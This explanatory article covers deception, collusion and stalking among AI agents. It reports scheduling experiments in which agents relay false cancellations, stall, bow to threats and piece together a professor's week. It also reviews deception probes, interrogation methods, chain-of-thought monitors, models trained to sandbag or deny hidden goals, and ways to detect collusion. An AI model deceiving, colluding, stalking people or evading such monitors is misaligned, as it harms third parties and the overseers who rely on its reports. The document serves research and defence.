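# Deception, collusion and stalking by AI agents: why they are hard to detect in advance and how they are investigated afterwards

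## Three kinds of covert misbehaviour, and an experiment that shows them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and sends messages over many steps, with little human supervision. Most agents today combine a large language model with a harness, the surrounding software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. Each agent has a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. When an agent handles only its principal's own files and accounts, the usual worry is that it will do the work badly or go beyond what its principal asked. When it deals with other people's agents, a further worry is that the agents can mislead each other.

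Arranging a meeting shows the difference. Suppose a professor wants half an hour with five teaching assistants, and each of the six has an agent with access to their calendar. The professor's agent proposes Tuesday at three, one assistant's agent replies that the assistant has a class then, the group settles on Wednesday, and the agents update all six calendars without anyone writing an email. The professor's agent has never seen the assistants' calendars and has no access to the other agents' instructions or the messages they send one another, so it can rely only on the messages it receives. A trust boundary separates the agents, meaning that neither side controls the other's systems and records or has to believe them.

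The principals' interests also overlap only partly. Everybody wants the meeting to happen, but one assistant wants to keep Wednesday free, and another may want to know where the professor is on Thursday evening for reasons unrelated to teaching.

Such arrangements already exist outside the laboratory. The Cosmos Institute has described a trial at Edge City, a residential gathering with a shared calendar. Attendees could install an agent that read the calendar, accepted invitations for them and negotiated with other attendees' agents.

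### Deception, collusion and stalking

Deception means knowingly causing another party to believe something false, for a purpose. An assistant's agent deceives if it reports that a seminar has moved when it has not, so as to free the slot. Misleading silence and misleading truths count as well as lies. This definition is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear what it means for one to know something. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, leaves out intentions and counts as deception any signal that leads the receiver to a false belief and to an action from which the system benefits. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) replaces belief with conduct, so that an algorithm deceives a target about a proposition if it causes the target to act as though the proposition were true, the proposition is false, and the algorithm does not itself operate as though it were true.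 An investigator can check that last condition against a log, the stored record of what an agent did. An agent meets the condition if it announces the end of a seminar but keeps the seminar in its own principal's calendar.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that definitions of deception that ignore its cause are useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model produced a falsehood. A model may repeat a common misconception because its training made the false continuation likely, or it may favour a false statement because of its expected misleading effect. Human misuse of a model's output is a third case, and it matters most for the experiments described below.

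Collusion is coordination between agents that benefits them or their principals at the expense of others and breaks the rules they work under. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that there is no universal definition, though most accounts include secrecy and harm to a third party. Economists also distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. Both intent and communication are hard to establish in software. After German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing programs in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the programs had adapted to collude, but add that it may be hard to attribute intent to such basic programs.

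Stalking means using agents to learn a person's whereabouts or habits, or to get near them, without their knowledge or consent. The professor's free hours are ordinary information for an assistant who needs a meeting, but a full week of them, with the names of the appointments in between, shows where the professor goes and when. Stalking can also involve collusion, as when several agents divide the questions among themselves, or deception, as when one of them hides who is asking.

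Someone might catch this misbehaviour at three points, which the false report about the seminar illustrates. Detection in advance means identifying the behaviour before it does harm, by testing before deployment. The developer of the assistant's agent would have to provoke the lie in a trial, but Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, and an agent on its own has no counterpart to deceive. Runtime detection means identifying the behaviour while it is happening, early enough to stop it. The professor's agent, or a monitor (a program, model or person that watches agent activity and raises alarms), would have to recognise the falsehood between the message's arrival and the change to the calendar, perhaps within seconds. Post hoc investigation means establishing afterwards, from records, what happened, who did it and why. The organiser can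 confirm that the seminar never moved, and investigators can find in the log who claimed otherwise, but by then the professor has missed the seminar.

### Honest agents at work

Researchers have begun to test agents against people and against one another. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a live Discord chat server and gave them email accounts, file storage and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks. Some made ordinary requests, while others acted as adversaries, impersonating the agents' owners or planting malicious instructions. The team counted ten vulnerabilities and six instances of safe behaviour.

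In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington had agents schedule meetings on behalf of both sides. They used two scenarios. In the first, one to seven students each sought a thirty-minute meeting with a Professor Alvarez, whose calendar also held time for grant writing and paper revisions. In the second, the professor's agent had to find one half-hour for a course staff meeting with up to seven teaching assistants, whose timetables left few common gaps. Every instance had more than one workable solution. The agents ran on the OpenClaw harness and exchanged messages through a central server.

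The researchers compared two configurations. In one, every agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the other, one agent, typically the professor's, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest used GPT-5.4. They ran each setting ten times, so a rate of 10% means one run. Language-model agents summarised the transcripts and grouped recurring behaviours, and a person then checked selected findings against the original messages and calendars.

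Before introducing an adversary, the team tested honest agents. A run succeeded only if everyone agreed on the times and kept every commitment already in their calendars. Results depended heavily on the harness. When the professor's agent used a separate model session for each correspondent, the mixed configuration failed every staff meeting with three or more assistants, because the session talking to one assistant could not see what another had said. With one shared session, it booked the seven-assistant meeting in 90% of runs. Agents also sent many unnecessary messages. In the all-GPT configuration with separate sessions, a professor and a single student booked their meeting every time but exchanged 162 messages on average, mostly because the agents kept acknowledging each other's acknowledgements after the booking.

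A missing appointment or a stray disclosure is weak evidence of malice, because honest agents produce both. Some student agents wrongly deleted existing meetings with an adviser to make room for Professor Alvarez, which is exactly what a deceived agent does. The professor's Opus agent, working from a shared session, sent updates about some students' meetings to other students' agents, leaking personal information with no adversary involved.

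### Four attacks and a staller

The researchers then replaced one honest assistant's agent with one that answered promptly but kept making excuses for its principal. With direct messages, the all-GPT configuration's bookings fell from 70% to 20% of runs with three assistants, stayed at 50% with five, and fell to zero with seven. The mixed configuration's bookings fell from between 80% and 100% to 40% at each size. Group messaging gave no protection. With three, five and seven assistants, the all-GPT configuration booked 0%, 10% and 10% of meetings, and the mixed configuration booked 30%, 50% and 30%.

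The staller exploited a gap in the task. Nobody had told the professor's agent how many assistants were enough for a meeting, or who could postpone it. GPT-5.4 often booked the meeting with the assistants who were available, then cancelled it when the staller objected. Opus often left it unbooked while waiting for the professor to decide. An invented excuse reads the same as a real clash, and neither agent had a rule it could apply without knowing which one it was dealing with.

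The remaining experiments tested deception, social pressure and stalking. In the deception runs, with one professor and one student, one agent falsely told the other that another commitment in the desired slot had been cancelled. In the social pressure runs, one of two students' agents had instructions to threaten the professor's agent with a discrimination complaint to the department unless it dropped a prior commitment and accepted a particular time. Stalking was tested in two ways. In one, a student asked a mutual acquaintance to host a gathering and invite the target without revealing who was behind it. In the other, an adversary had five students' agents each ask about the professor's availability on one weekday, and then combined the answers.

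| Attack | Every agent GPT-5.4 | One agent Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| False cancellation, professor's agent to student's | 100% | 30% |
| False cancellation, student's agent to professor's | 100% | 20% |
| Social pressure on the professor's agent | 30% | 10% |
| Target invited through an acquaintance | 10% | 20% |
| Target invited and instigator still hidden | 10% | 0% |
| Professor's week rebuilt from one-day requests | 60% | 30% |

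*Share of runs in which the attack succeeded, from Chugh and colleagues. In the invitation runs the acquaintance's agent was the one that used Opus.*

The models refused direct requests to lie to or deceive another agent. But when a malicious principal told its own agent about the false cancellation as if it were a fact, the agent passed it on. On the strict definition, the principal was therefore the deceiver, because the agent only reported what it had heard. The receiving agents treated the unverified claim as sufficient authority to change a calendar, sometimes after recognising that it was unverified. In one successful attack, Alvarez's agent deleted an existing commitment and booked the student in its place. In a failed attack, the same agent had no better means of knowing the truth, but it demanded verification and offered another time.

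Refusals like those Chugh and colleagues met are not universal. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) examined runs in which one agent tries to win another's approval by deception, and found a false claim in 77% of the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Grok 4.20 made one in more than 99% of theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 69% of its runs and made a false claim in 39%. The second agent approved in 40% to 44% of transcripts that contained a false claim, compared with 27% of those that did not. The average increase seems modest, and it varied between test environments. In one, approval rose from 16% to 48% when a false claim was present, and in another only from 44% to 48%. Whether a lie helps to win approval seems to depend a good deal on the situation. The scheduling task, where a single false sentence removes the only obstacle to a booking, probably favours the liar.

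Social pressure is coercion, so it works without making the recipient believe anything false. It belongs with the others because it also arrives as a message that the recipient has to evaluate on its own. Some attacking agents made the threat openly, and others softened it into a request for accommodation. When the attack succeeded, GPT-5.4 moved the professor's earlier commitment or booked over it, while Opus shortened the professor's attendance at it.

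The invitation attack mostly failed. Often the instigator's agent refused to send the request, and in other runs the acquaintance's agent never invited the target. Opus, as the acquaintance's agent, revealed who the instigator was. In one all-GPT run, though, the attack succeeded. The acquaintance's agent agreed to keep the secret, and the target booked the gathering without learning who had arranged it. Chugh and colleagues call these guardrails unreliable and point out that a successful attack could endanger someone's life. One success in ten runs gives a poor estimate of the success rate, but it shows that the attack is possible with a current harness and a safety-trained model.

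The success rates of 60% and 30% for the calendar attack understate the exposure. In every run, in both configurations, the professor's agent disclosed the professor's availability and named the commitments on the calendar. The unsuccessful runs failed because the attackers made mistakes in reporting, relaying or recording the answers, and more careful attackers would presumably have obtained the whole week's schedule every time. This is also the only one of the experiments that shows collusion, though in a limited form. The students' agents worked together because an adversary had divided the questions among them, and the study provides no evidence that agents would devise such a scheme unprompted.

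### How much weight the rates can bear

With only ten runs, the estimated rates are very uncertain. The standard exact 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and about 69% to 100% for ten in ten. The difference between 100% and 30% for the professor's false cancellation is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 60% and 30% for the calendar could easily be.

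Even the large gap does not show that Opus is the safer model. Chugh and colleagues refined their attack prompts on the all-GPT configuration, then applied them unchanged to the mixed one. They expect that further refinement, which a real attacker would do, might raise the mixed configuration's figures. In the runs where the student deceives the professor, the student's agent used GPT-5.4 in both configurations and only the recipient changed. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the fall from 100% to 20% reflects a more sceptical recipient or prompts tuned to a GPT recipient.

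All the results also come from one low-stakes task with few participants. Scheduling suits an experiment because success is easy to score, but agents that negotiate contracts or move money may well have stricter instructions about whom to believe. The rates describe what happens once a principal has decided to attack, so they don't show how often principals would.

More broadly, Chugh and colleagues argue from the experiments that deception might be undecidable at runtime and identifiable only afterwards, and that collusion might be invisible to any individual agent. By "undecidable" they mean that the recipient of a statement may not have the information needed to tell whether it is true at the moment of decision. This is a weaker claim than the usual sense of the word, that no algorithm can always solve the problem. Collusion is hard to see for a similar reason. Each student's question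 about one weekday is plausible, and the professor's agent has no part in the private conversations that link the five questions to a common purpose. Chugh and colleagues are right to hedge both claims, since the experiments measured whether attacks succeeded and did not test any purpose-built detector.

### A proposal in five layers

Chugh and colleagues conclude that better models will not be enough, because dishonest agents will improve along with honest ones. They propose a "social harness" alongside the personal harness that serves an agent's principal. The social harness is software that governs the agent's dealings with parties it has no reason to trust. It has five layers, each building on those below.

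The lowest layer gives agents verifiable identities. Each agent's harness signs outgoing messages so that recipients can check which agent sent them and for which principal. The second layer delivers messages reliably and in order, and supports group operations such as collecting everyone's answers before anyone proposes a time. These two layers are meant to prevent whole classes of failure, including impersonation.

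The third and fourth layers detect misbehaviour at runtime. A personal firewall checks that each incoming message has the correct form. It then uses a quarantined model session to check whether the sender has the authority to say what it says and whether the request fits the principal's policies. Shared collaboration norms set out who may speak next and about what. For high-value tasks, these norms are written as a formal contract, which the firewall can compare messages against. The fifth layer consists of social institutions, which investigate misconduct afterwards, for instance from signed conversation records, and impose consequences on those responsible.

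Testing before deployment is not a separate layer. This fits the paper's description of a setting where different principals independently configure agents with different models and harnesses, so no single developer could test the combination.

The harness is a design, and the experiments tested only one part of it, a group channel that delivers messages to everyone in the same order. The channel sharply cut the number of messages, but agents still talked over one another because each began its reply before the latest message had reached it. Some layers would have been more effective against the attacks than others. Verified identities would have stopped none of the false cancellations, since each lying agent wrote under its own name. A contract that fixed a quorum would have made the stalling ineffective. A firewall could have blocked an unauthorised cancellation if somebody had set rules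 for who may cancel what. For example, a course instructor's agent may announce a new deadline to students, but a student's agent may not announce one to the instructor. The firewall could also have removed the names of the professor's appointments from the replies. But there would have been little reason to block any one student's question about whether the professor was free on Monday, so the design relies on its fifth layer for that case.

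## Why a lie often cannot be recognised when it is told

In the false-cancellation experiment, claims like "The other meeting was cancelled" were enough to make agents delete real commitments. An agent could send such a message in four situations. The meeting may really have been cancelled. The agent may have misread a calendar. It may know that the meeting is going ahead and be lying. Or its principal may have lied to it, so that it passes on a false claim it believes. The message is worded the same way in all four cases, so reading it more closely does not show which one applies.

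Older work on distributed computing assumes that participants follow a precisely specified protocol. Chugh and colleagues contrast this with agents that write ordinary sentences. A harmful message from such an agent can be valid in itself, so the recipient has no inconsistency to find.

### The parts of a lie and who can observe them

Deception means making a false statement, knowing it is false, in order to mislead. The recipient of a message has the words, the sender's identity and its own principal's records. The operator running the sending agent also has the agent's instructions, the files it opened and the results its tools returned. Often the operator has the chain of thought too, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. An operator that runs the model on its own machines can also record activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text.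 A later investigator depends on what the parties kept and will release.

| | Recipient | Sender's operator | Later investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | Only if it can check the fact or ask someone who knows | Often, from files and tool results | Usually, once the event has passed |
| The sender knew | No | Sometimes, from the transcript, reasoning or activations | Sometimes, from the same records if they survive |
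| The sender aimed to mislead | No, though it can guess from who benefits | Sometimes, from instructions and reasoning | By inference from instructions and actions |

*What each party can normally observe about a message from another principal's agent.*

When an agent unknowingly relays a lie for its principal, only the principal knows the claim is false and intends to deceive. The agent's transcript shows only that it repeated the claim honestly. If the principal is also the operator, they have the best access to the evidence and the least reason to share it.

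Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, observe that when a chat model contradicts itself, it is hard to tell which statement reflects its belief, because the model only produces text. An agent also acts, and its actions are better evidence of what it believes. For example, an agent may keep a meeting on its calendar after telling someone that the meeting was cancelled. But the recipient of that message cannot see the sender's calendar, which is across a trust boundary.

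### Claims that only time can check

An agent can check some claims immediately. If a student's agent writes that the professor is free at three, the professor's agent can look at the calendar. A claim made on Monday that an assistant will turn up on Wednesday can't be confirmed until Wednesday. Some claims can never be checked, such as that a principal had a headache or would have refused a higher price. Many of the excuses a stalling agent might make are of this kind.

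Whether a claim can be verified depends as much on the time available as on its content. The cancellation is easy to verify if the organiser of the other meeting replies within a minute. If the organiser is asleep, the answer won't come until morning, and if nobody asks, the truth won't be known until somebody goes to the meeting room. An agent that must answer within seconds has to treat the claim as unverified, even though the truth will be plain the next day.

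Sometimes the recipient can act in a way that it can later undo. The professor's agent could book the new meeting provisionally and leave the old one in the calendar until someone confirms the cancellation. This limits the damage but does not detect the lie, and the slot stays double-booked in the meantime. However, the agent cannot take back an address it has disclosed, and a payment may be hard to recover. Chugh and colleagues point out that an agent can cause irreversible side effects while it is still composing a message, even if the system later discards the message.

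Learning later that a claim was false also does not show that it was a lie. If the professor learns on Tuesday that the meeting went ahead without her, she still does not know whether the sender was mistaken, lying or misinformed.

### What authority and a second source can settle

A recipient that cannot judge whether a sender is honest can still check the sender's authority, as the proposed firewall would. When the organiser's agent announces that a meeting is off, the announcement itself cancels the meeting, so there is little room for it to be false. If anyone else's agent says the same thing, it is only reporting a cancellation, and that report may be false.

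A rule that accepts cancellations only from organisers also rejects correct reports from honest bystanders. Checks on authority do not help when the proper source has an interest in lying. For example, an assistant's agent is the proper source on whether the assistant is busy, but it is also the agent with an interest in lying about it. Signed messages do not help here, because the agent can sign a false statement too.

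Asking a third party is a better check, because an organiser who confirms that the meeting is going ahead shows that the claim is false. But the check depends on the third party's independence, since two agents that heard of the cancellation from the same dishonest principal will confirm each other's story in good faith. Asking also tells the third party that the professor has another engagement in that slot, or at least that someone wants to know about it.

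These checks are often enough for a calendar, because the professor's agent mainly has to establish whether the meeting is off. They don't show whether the sender lied, which matters when the agent has to decide whether to rely on the next message. Chugh and colleagues state flatly that an agent cannot judge another agent's sincerity. They add that formal languages for communication between agents assume that beliefs and intentions are explicitly specified, and language models do not provide such specifications.

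### Probes that examine the sender's activations

Researchers have therefore used probes to look for signs of lying inside the model. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, in this case to tell deceptive statements from honest ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

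Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) developed an influential probe. They gave a model simple facts as its answers, paired each fact with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and cut the sentence off before its final words. Because the sentence no longer made a complete claim, the probe had to learn the difference that the instruction made. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for flagging a response. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive responses caught fell to 73.2%.

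Probes of this type also transfer poorly from one sort of lie to another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to compare design choices, and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance. Across ten deception datasets, the standard wording gave a mean AUROC of 0.689 and the best single alternative 0.721. Picking a different probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but this is an upper bound because the team picked the probes after seeing the scores. Picking the right probe in deployment would require knowing what kind of lie to expect.

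Liars' Bench, a test collection that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, shows the same weakness. Its lies differ in subject and in the model's reason for telling them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested seven types of probe on four subsets of Liars' Bench, using the model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

| What the model lies about | Standard linear probe | Probe trained on the same subset |
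|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, on instruction | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

*AUROC on four parts of Liars' Bench, from Moustafa and colleagues, with activations taken about two-thirds of the way through the network. The right-hand column uses activations from a follow-up question about deception.*

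A score of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, because the probe consistently rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The right-hand column shows that the activations did carry a usable signal, but a probe trained on other lies had learned something different. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports a similar problem with changes of writing style. Probes that scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks became unreliable when the style shifted, and training on more varied styles restored the mean score to about 0.98 on styles that were not in the training data.

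*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to supply that variety, with a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Its larger probes combine information from several layers of the network and many words of the text. The aim is to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. If an agent's calendar tool has just shown a meeting as confirmed and the agent writes that it is cancelled, the transcript alone proves the falsehood, which the paper calls contextual. It calls a falsehood introspective when the transcript does not settle what the model believes.

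The researchers trained the probes on contextual falsehoods, then tested them on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. After each step, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, supplied the answers "yes" and "no" in turn, and compared the probe's scores. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps. On the largest Qwen model, one probe detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than a monitor using the model Kimi K3.

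Those results make probes a serious tool for operators, and a probe costs far less to run than a second large model. But the monitors they were compared with could not see the agent's reasoning, so the results do not show that probes beat monitors that can. Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false positives may be a problem in real deployments, where honest messages would vastly outnumber lies. Their probes also do not target statements that are true but misleading.

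### Questioning the model

Another approach is to question the model after a suspect statement. In a method Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2023, an examiner asks a fixed list of yes-or-no questions unrelated to the statement, then uses a classifier to check the answers for a pattern that tends to follow a lie. Cooney and colleagues tested a version with 50 questions. They also tested a more direct method of their own, in which they asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and applied a probe to the activations behind its yes-or-no answer.

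Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed, so guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt told the model to lie, the unrelated questions scored 0.85, the direct question with a probe 0.81, and the earlier Goldowsky-Dill probe 0.85. Across the 31 models tested, all three methods did better on more capable models.

The detectors did worse when the lying came from training. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models with hidden behaviours that they would deny if asked. One, for example, invented academic citations in answers about AI safety, and another deliberately did badly at maths questions in English. Scores fell to 0.50 for the unrelated questions, 0.52 for the earlier probe and 0.65 for the direct question with a probe. In June 2026 Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors could not support high-confidence claims about what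 a model believes.

By October, Hollinsworth and colleagues had got much better results on eight models, seven of them built to those earlier designs and one to their own. Their probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the eight, about 0.82 on the two that concealed the user's gender, and 0.63 on the maths model. The best of Cooney's probes had averaged about 0.75, so more varied training data and larger probes seem to have improved detection a good deal. But both teams kept only lies that had left some sign in the model's reasoning, so neither set of figures covers a model that conceals its goal there too.

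Simple questioning did about as well as the larger probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to a confession and to a denial. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for one of the probes. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) also found that asking a censored model to classify its own response was a strong baseline.

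A recipient could put such questions to the sending agent but would get only text back. The methods that perform well measure activations or the probabilities behind each possible answer, which a message does not include. The sender's operator also controls the agent's instructions and can decide which questions it answers. Even someone with full access might not be able to tell from an alarm what is true. In the experiments in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor could flag a problem with certainty and still fail to identify which of several contrary accounts was true.

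### Why nobody can be sure what the detectors detect

To test how well a lie detector works, researchers need examples they know to be lies and examples they know to be honest. To label these, they must know what the model believed and, for deception in the full sense, what it intended. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the field lacks such examples and that finding them is the main bottleneck.

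A lie can be hard to recognise partly because behaviour that misleads people may have no strategy behind it. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may be modelling its owner's beliefs, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice could likewise be following a reflex. To tell the difference, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the target believes.

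Role-play can also make a lie hard to recognise. One common benchmark casts the model as a guard who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and facial expression, then assured the President that everything was secure. The benchmark's rules would count this as a lie. Smith and colleagues think the model probably took the prompt for a fiction exercise, in which case it was not trying to fool anyone.

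A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, even with follow-up questions that reliably ended other role-plays. They consider it more accurate to say that the prompt had changed the model's belief about itself. The relayed cancellation is similar. A principal who gives an agent false information has arguably changed what the agent believes, so a detector that does not flag the agent for repeating that information is working correctly.

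Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. With enterprise customers, their probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false positive rate of 2%. When the system prompt marked the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona in some sense believes that it has no hidden goal. That may be right, but the result would look the same if the model was lying and the probe missed it.

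Cooney and colleagues tried to label lies more reliably by testing whether a planted belief affected other tasks. For example, a model that secretly believed its user was a woman chose feminine word endings when asked to translate a sentence into French. In their better version, models acted on the planted belief in 78% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 49% for an earlier model from Liars' Bench. They acknowledge a circularity in the method, since proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test lies that are detectable in at least one setting.

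Most lies used in tests are also told on instruction. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared these with spontaneous lies, which Llama-3.1-70B told when a scenario gave it an incentive to lie but no instruction to do so. A probe trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.98. Probes trained on instructed lies scored at most 0.89 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The gap was much larger when the probe also had to identify the type of lie. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous lies.

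Luikham also found almost no signal of a spontaneous lie at the last word of the prompt, just before the model began to answer. The study covers only one model. Another language model labelled the spontaneous lies, and it agreed with a human rater on 82% to 85% of a sample. If the pattern holds more widely, tests on instructed lies will overstate how well detectors catch spontaneous ones.

### When the model writes its intention down

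A simpler way to catch a lying model is to read its reasoning, where models often state what they are about to do. One of Cooney and colleagues' models, asked whether it thought the user was male or female, reasoned that it knew she was female and should deny it, then told her that it had no information about her gender. Smith and colleagues accept that labelling a response as deceptive is generally unambiguous when a model spells out its intent like this. They noted in 2025 that the most sophisticated known examples of deception still relied on written reasoning. In Cooney and colleagues' tests on trained liars, a judge model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, higher than every other method. On this evidence, an operator who reads the transcript can recognise lies when they are told.

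The reasoning is still an imperfect record. Cooney and colleagues caution that their judge had an advantage because they had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reports that a monitor can be unreliable even when it is given the full reasoning and told exactly which influence on the model to look for. Labels taken from reasoning share this limitation. For example, the rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) sensibly counts a case as not deceptive when the evidence is insufficient, but a lie that leaves no evidence is then also labelled not deceptive.

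Professor Alvarez's agent receives one sentence about a cancelled meeting. It cannot see the sender's reasoning, so even a perfect ability to interpret reasoning would not help it. If the sender's operator offered to forward the chain of thought, the agent could not tell from the text alone whether it was complete or genuine, and the operator might have invented the cancellation.

A company that hosts the sender's model is better placed to detect a lie, because it may have both the model's reasoning and its activations, and it does not necessarily share the principal's interest in the lie. But if the principal falsely told the agent that a meeting was off, the company would find only that statement and an agent repeating it in good faith. It too would have to ask someone who knew about the meeting to learn that the statement was false.

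## Why collusion is invisible to anyone who sees only one agent

Someone who knows about a meeting can expose a lie that it was cancelled, but agents can collude without saying anything false. The five questions about Professor Alvarez's calendar, each covering one day, were harmful because of the plan that connected them.

Suppose a company asks two agents from different suppliers to recommend product A or product B each day, and treats agreement between them as a sign of a good choice. Suppose also that honest agents would each pick A half the time, independently of each other. These two also each pick A half the time, but they always match because they secretly agreed on a list of picks in advance.

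Someone who watches only one of these colluding agents sees what looks like a series of coin tosses. An honest agent produces the same sequences with the same probabilities, so a test that flags 1% of honest agents will also flag 1% of these colluders, however sophisticated the test is.

An observer who sees both agents can detect collusion much more easily, by checking how often the two match. Two independent agents match on any one day with probability one half, so they match on k days running with probability 2^-k. But an observer who doesn't know which agents to suspect has to check every pair. Among 1,000 agents there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and some will match by luck.

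| Rounds | Chance that one honest pair always matches | Honest pairs expected to match, out of 499,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 488 |
| 20 | 1 in about 1.05 million | 0.48 |
| 30 | 1 in about 1.07 billion | 0.0005 |

After 20 rounds, a perfect match is suspicious but could well be luck. After 30, luck is no longer a serious explanation. Colluders can delay detection by matching less often. If they match in three rounds out of four, they will typically agree in 15 rounds out of 20. An honest pair matches at least that often about 2% of the time, so about 10,300 innocent pairs among the 1,000 agents would do the same.

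Seeing two agents may not be enough either. If a third agent picks A when the first two agree and B when they differ, any two of the three look independent, although any two picks together determine the third. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) count 2^n − n − 1 possible groups of two or more among n agents. A committee of four has 11 such groups, but for 1,000 agents the number has 302 digits, so even an observer with every log has to decide which patterns to look for.

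### When two copies of one model agree

The calculation rules out luck, but the agents could still match without colluding. Two copies of the same language model share their training and therefore their preferences, so they will often give the same answer to the same prompt. They may also react in the same way to public information. If both recommend A whenever the morning's news is good, they can match for 30 days without any contact.

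To distinguish collusion from coordination, Rose and colleagues make communication part of their definition. A group colludes if its members have communicated, directly, through intermediaries or by observing one another's actions, and this leads them to act harmfully. Agents that merely make the same choice are coordinating. The strict version of the definition adds a causal test, under which the harmful action must disappear when the communication is removed. Checking this requires rerunning the episode without the messages, which is not always possible, so the researchers use a weaker version that requires only that communication and harmful action occur together.

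Researchers in a laboratory can cut the channel between the agents and run them again, but an investigator of a real incident usually has only one run. The nearest substitute is probably a comparison with other copies of the same model that faced similar choices and had no contact. If those copies match 95% of the time, 30 matches in a row between two suspects are very weak evidence of collusion, because copies with no contact would do the same about one time in five.

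### Properties of sets of executions

A trace is the record of one run of a system from start to finish. Many security rules, such as "the agent never opens the payroll file", are trace properties, which each run either satisfies or breaks. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced a broader class, called hyperproperties, which includes requirements that can't be checked from any single run. Formally, a trace property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of trace properties. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all traces it can produce is one of the sets in that hyperproperty.

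Secure information flow is the usual example of a property that can't be checked from a single run. It requires that nothing an outsider observes depends on a secret. One run shows an output but not whether the output depended on the secret, so checking requires another run with a different secret and everything else unchanged. Service-level agreements can have the same form, since a promise about average response time constrains many requests together rather than any single request.

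Checking whether the two agents picked the same product on all 30 days requires the complete logs of both agents, so nobody with only one agent's log can do it. Even the combined logs are not enough by themselves to tell whether a match came from coordination, coincidence or a shared cause. The claim that the agents would have picked differently without contact is about runs that never took place, so it can only be tested by comparing many executions.

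Researchers have developed ways to check hyperproperties automatically. Standard temporal logics, the formal languages engineers use to state rules about a system's behavior, refer to one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) extended them so that a rule can refer to several runs at once. Monitoring such rules can take a lot of memory, because a new run may conflict with any earlier one and the simplest solution is to store them all. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) shows how to keep only the runs that most tightly constrain later ones and still reach the same verdict.

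Later work is closer to the case of agents on separate systems. *Monitoring Hyperproperties with Circuits* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2022) combines the verdicts of ordinary monitors, each watching one trace, through a structure resembling a logic circuit. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024) ties each trace to a location. The paper's monitors cover every hypersafety property, meaning any property whose violations can always be exposed by a finite set of finite observations.

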